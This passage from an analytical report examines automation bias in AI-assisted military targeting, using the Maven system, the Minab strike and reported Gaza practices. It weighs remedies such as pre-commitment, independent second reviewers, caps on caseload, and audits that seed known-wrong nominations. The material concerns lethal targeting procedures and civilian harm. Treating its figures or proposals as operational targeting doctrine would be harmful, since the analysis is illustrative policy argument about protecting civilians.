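Training would probably be more useful to analysts if it covered the software's specific errors. A general warning that the software can be wrong applies equally to every nomination. Reviewers can better decide where to spend their time if they know, for example, that the software confuses water tankers with fuel lorries and that its list of clinics dates from March. However, the ICRC points out that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that nobody can anticipate in testing. Reviewers who have learned last year's errors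 may look for tankers while the software is mislabelling ambulances. Repeated warnings could also lead them to reject good advice from the software.

The evidence on whether accountability reduces errors is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots feel accountable did not reduce their errors. But *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer errors when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. One possible explanation is that people respond when they expect to have to justify a particular decision, but not to a general reminder that they are in charge. If so, repeating that commanders are responsible will do little to improve review.

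What people are held accountable for also matters. Analysts working on targets in Gaza reportedly believed their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced, which would make them accountable for speed.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the software's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, using decisions about replacing ingredients in meals. In one design participants decided first, in another they had to wait for the advice, and in a third they saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most, so a headquarters that chose its software by user preference might reject them.

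People who decide before seeing the software's answer can still rely on it too much. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells made their own assessments first, yet replaced some of them with worse ones from the AI. But deciding first does leave a record of the initial answer, so supervisors can see how often people changed their answers after seeing the software's and whether the changes were improvements.

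In targeting, the analyst usually sees the software's label first. A headquarters could instead give the analyst a recent image and the coordinates without the label, and ask what the place is. Some of the images should show places that nobody has nominated as targets, or the analyst would soon assume that every image contained one. At Minab, this would have shown the painted walls and the playground to an analyst who had not yet read that the site was military.

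This procedure would take longer, and some objects cannot be identified from an image alone. The procedure works best for fixed sites, where there is time to ask someone who has not seen the file.

### Explanations and detail

Explaining an AI's recommendations, a popular remedy, can increase reliance on bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people likewise trusted a poor aid more after learning why it might fail. In the Israeli experiments, more detail also removed the extra reluctance to approve strikes based on software.

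To be useful, an explanation must give the reviewer something to check. "The vehicle pattern matches a brigade headquarters" only describes the software's reasoning. If the software instead shows that the label comes from a 2013 record and attaches the latest image, the reviewer could compare the two and find a mistake.

Kupfer and colleagues gave some participants highly aggregated summaries and others more detailed data. Participants with the summaries spent less time on that level of the dashboard, and the researchers recommend showing more detailed data. Less time could mean less careful checking, but summaries also take less time to read. Adding raw data to every folder could further burden reviewers who are already overloaded. A better compromise might be a short folder that always includes the date of the evidence, the newest image and anything that contradicts the label.

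### A second reviewer

Suppose one reviewer catches 40 of every 100 wrong nominations. A second reviewer who is just as good and makes mistakes independently would catch 40 per cent of the remaining 60, or 24 more. But mistakes are unlikely to be independent when both people read the same folder. Suppose the folder contains no sign of the error in 50 of the 100 cases, and each reviewer independently catches 80 per cent of the errors in the other 50. The first reviewer still catches 40, but the second catches only eight more.

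Requiring a second signature may not make review more effective. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students did no better than people working alone. The first reviewer may also check less carefully, knowing that somebody else will look.

A second reviewer is more useful when they have different evidence or answer a different question. A 2026 War on the Rocks commentary describes how British doctrine divides advice between a legal adviser, who considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser, who considers whether it would be wise. This keeps them from duplicating work, but both could still assume that someone else had identified the target correctly. The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, who worked from maps of civilian sites, offered a more independent check.

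The same commentary proposes using AI as a "live red team" that continuously tests targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could help reviewers handle the volume of nominations, since software can challenge every one. But a program that drew on the same outdated database would have had no basis for challenging the entry for Minab. The commentary also acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the system saved.

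Maven has removed some of the steps at which another person would see a case. According to Lyngaas, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised it in March 2026 for replacing eight or nine systems that people had moved detections between by hand. Moving the data was slow and probably a weak check, but it meant that someone saw each case again.

### Limits on the number of cases

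None of the experiments described here tested a cap on nominations per reviewer, and none of the four policy texts sets one. The evidence for a cap is indirect. Attention declines during long watches, and time pressure made the pathologists' AI-related errors larger, though not more frequent. The ICRC's recommendations also cite 2016 US Army guidance that recognised "tactical patience", or slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

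If each reviewer is limited to 12 nominations per eight-hour shift, which allows 40 minutes for each, a force that wants to handle 100 a day needs nine reviewers. The cap makes any shortage of reviewers visible. Without it, the time spent on each review can shrink unnoticed. The extra nominations must wait for review, because if a commander can approve them without it, the cap limits the reviewers' workload but doesn't protect the people a mistaken strike would harm.

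The War on the Rocks commentary calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That is the average interval between strikes, so it equals the time per decision only if one team handles every strike in sequence. Thirty teams working in parallel would have about 43 minutes per strike, and staff can review fixed targets before a war starts. The figure is still a useful warning when a single commander must personally approve every strike.

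Giving reviewers more time does not help if they check the wrong thing, as in Gaza, where they reportedly checked only a target's sex.

### Palantir's second check

After Minab, Palantir reportedly added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. The public evidence for this comes from one anonymous person who spoke to Bloomberg. Palantir also has a commercial reason to advertise such improvements. In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company as focusing on civilian protection.

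The function's value depends on what it examines. Comparing dates would only produce more warnings like the ones commanders reportedly overrode, whereas searching recent images might reveal a change of use. The function could have found the analyst's 2019 note only if someone had connected Maven to the system that held it.

Even a useful second check could make people less careful. Before Minab, some Centcom staff already expected Maven to flag stale information. A function that actually looks for it would make that expectation more reasonable, and a target without a warning would seem safer than before.

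An invented example shows when this would matter. Without the function, reviewers catch 40 of 100 wrong nominations. With it, they reject 90 per cent of the wrong nominations it flags. But they check the rest less carefully, so they catch only 10 per cent of the wrong nominations it misses.

| Wrong nominations the function flags | Caught among flagged | Caught among unflagged | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
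| 70 of 100 | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| 30 of 100 | 27 | 7 | 34 |

In this example, the function must flag about 38 of the 100 to do any good. If it flags fewer, adding it lets more wrong nominations through. False alarms would raise this threshold, because reviewers who see many of them will start to ignore the flags too. A display listing which sources the function had searched, and when each was last updated, might reduce the danger by showing reviewers what nobody had checked.

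The Pentagon could test this by giving similar teams the same cases, with and without the function, and including errors the function cannot detect. A test containing only outdated records would overstate the function's value because it would not measure any harm to reviewers' detection of other errors.

### How to audit the reviewers

An armed force can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by putting cases it knows are wrong into a training queue. Airport security services similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The reviewers should not know which cases are wrong, and the queue must have no connection to real weapons.

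If a headquarters inserts 25 wrong cases, such as clinics labelled as command posts, into the review queue and reviewers reject ten, the catch rate is 40 per cent. If reviewers performed equally well on real nominations, about 60 of every 100 wrong ones would pass.

With only 25 cases, the 95 per cent interval for the catch rate runs from about 21 to 61 per cent, so the number that pass could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 79. If reviewers rejected 100 of 250 wrong cases, the catch rate would still be 40 per cent, but the interval would narrow to about 34 to 46. The small audit can show that a headquarters has a serious problem, but not whether a modest change in procedure has helped.

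The average may also hide poor detection of one type of error. For example, the 25 cases might include ten mislabelled vehicles, of which reviewers caught nine, and 15 buildings whose use had changed, of which they caught one. If almost all real errors involve outdated records like those for the buildings, the actual catch rate will be much closer to 7 per cent than 40.

The wrong cases should also be rare, because people miss more of what they seldom see. If half the queue is wrong, reviewers will soon become suspicious and catch more errors than they would at work. For the 25 wrong cases to make up 5 per cent of the queue, it must also include 475 correct ones. At 40 minutes each, all 500 would take about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts. That is a lot of time, but a force that can't spare it for testing probably can't give reviewers enough time to review real cases properly either.

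The correct cases are also needed to interpret the result. Two teams might each reject ten of the 25 wrong cases, a catch rate of 40 per cent. If Team A also rejects 19 of the 475 correct cases (4 per cent) and Team B rejects 190 (40 per cent), Team B is as likely to reject a correct nomination as a wrong one, which is no better than choosing at random. The next table applies the same rates to 2,000 real nominations, of which 100 are wrong.

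| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations rejected | 40 | 40 |
| Correct nominations rejected | 76 | 760 |
| Nominations approved | 1,884 | 1,200 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 3.2% | 5% |

Team B approves fewer nominations, but its list contains the same share of errors as the software's original list. If 760 of its 800 rejections turn out to be mistaken, a commander may begin to overrule them all, including the 40 that would have saved civilians.

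A force would also need to keep records that let investigators trace each decision. The War on the Rocks commentary notes that after the mistaken Kabul strike in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. If nobody can trace how software nominated a target, investigators may learn that the reviewer failed but not what misled that person.

An audit will change little if nobody has to act on it. The commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus criticizes the lack of any rule requiring the Pentagon, after a strike causes grave civilian harm, to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. A force could set a limit that applies before such harm occurs, for example by halting new target nominations whenever the audited catch rate falls below an agreed level. Commanders would have to choose that level before a war, when they are not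 yet waiting for targets.
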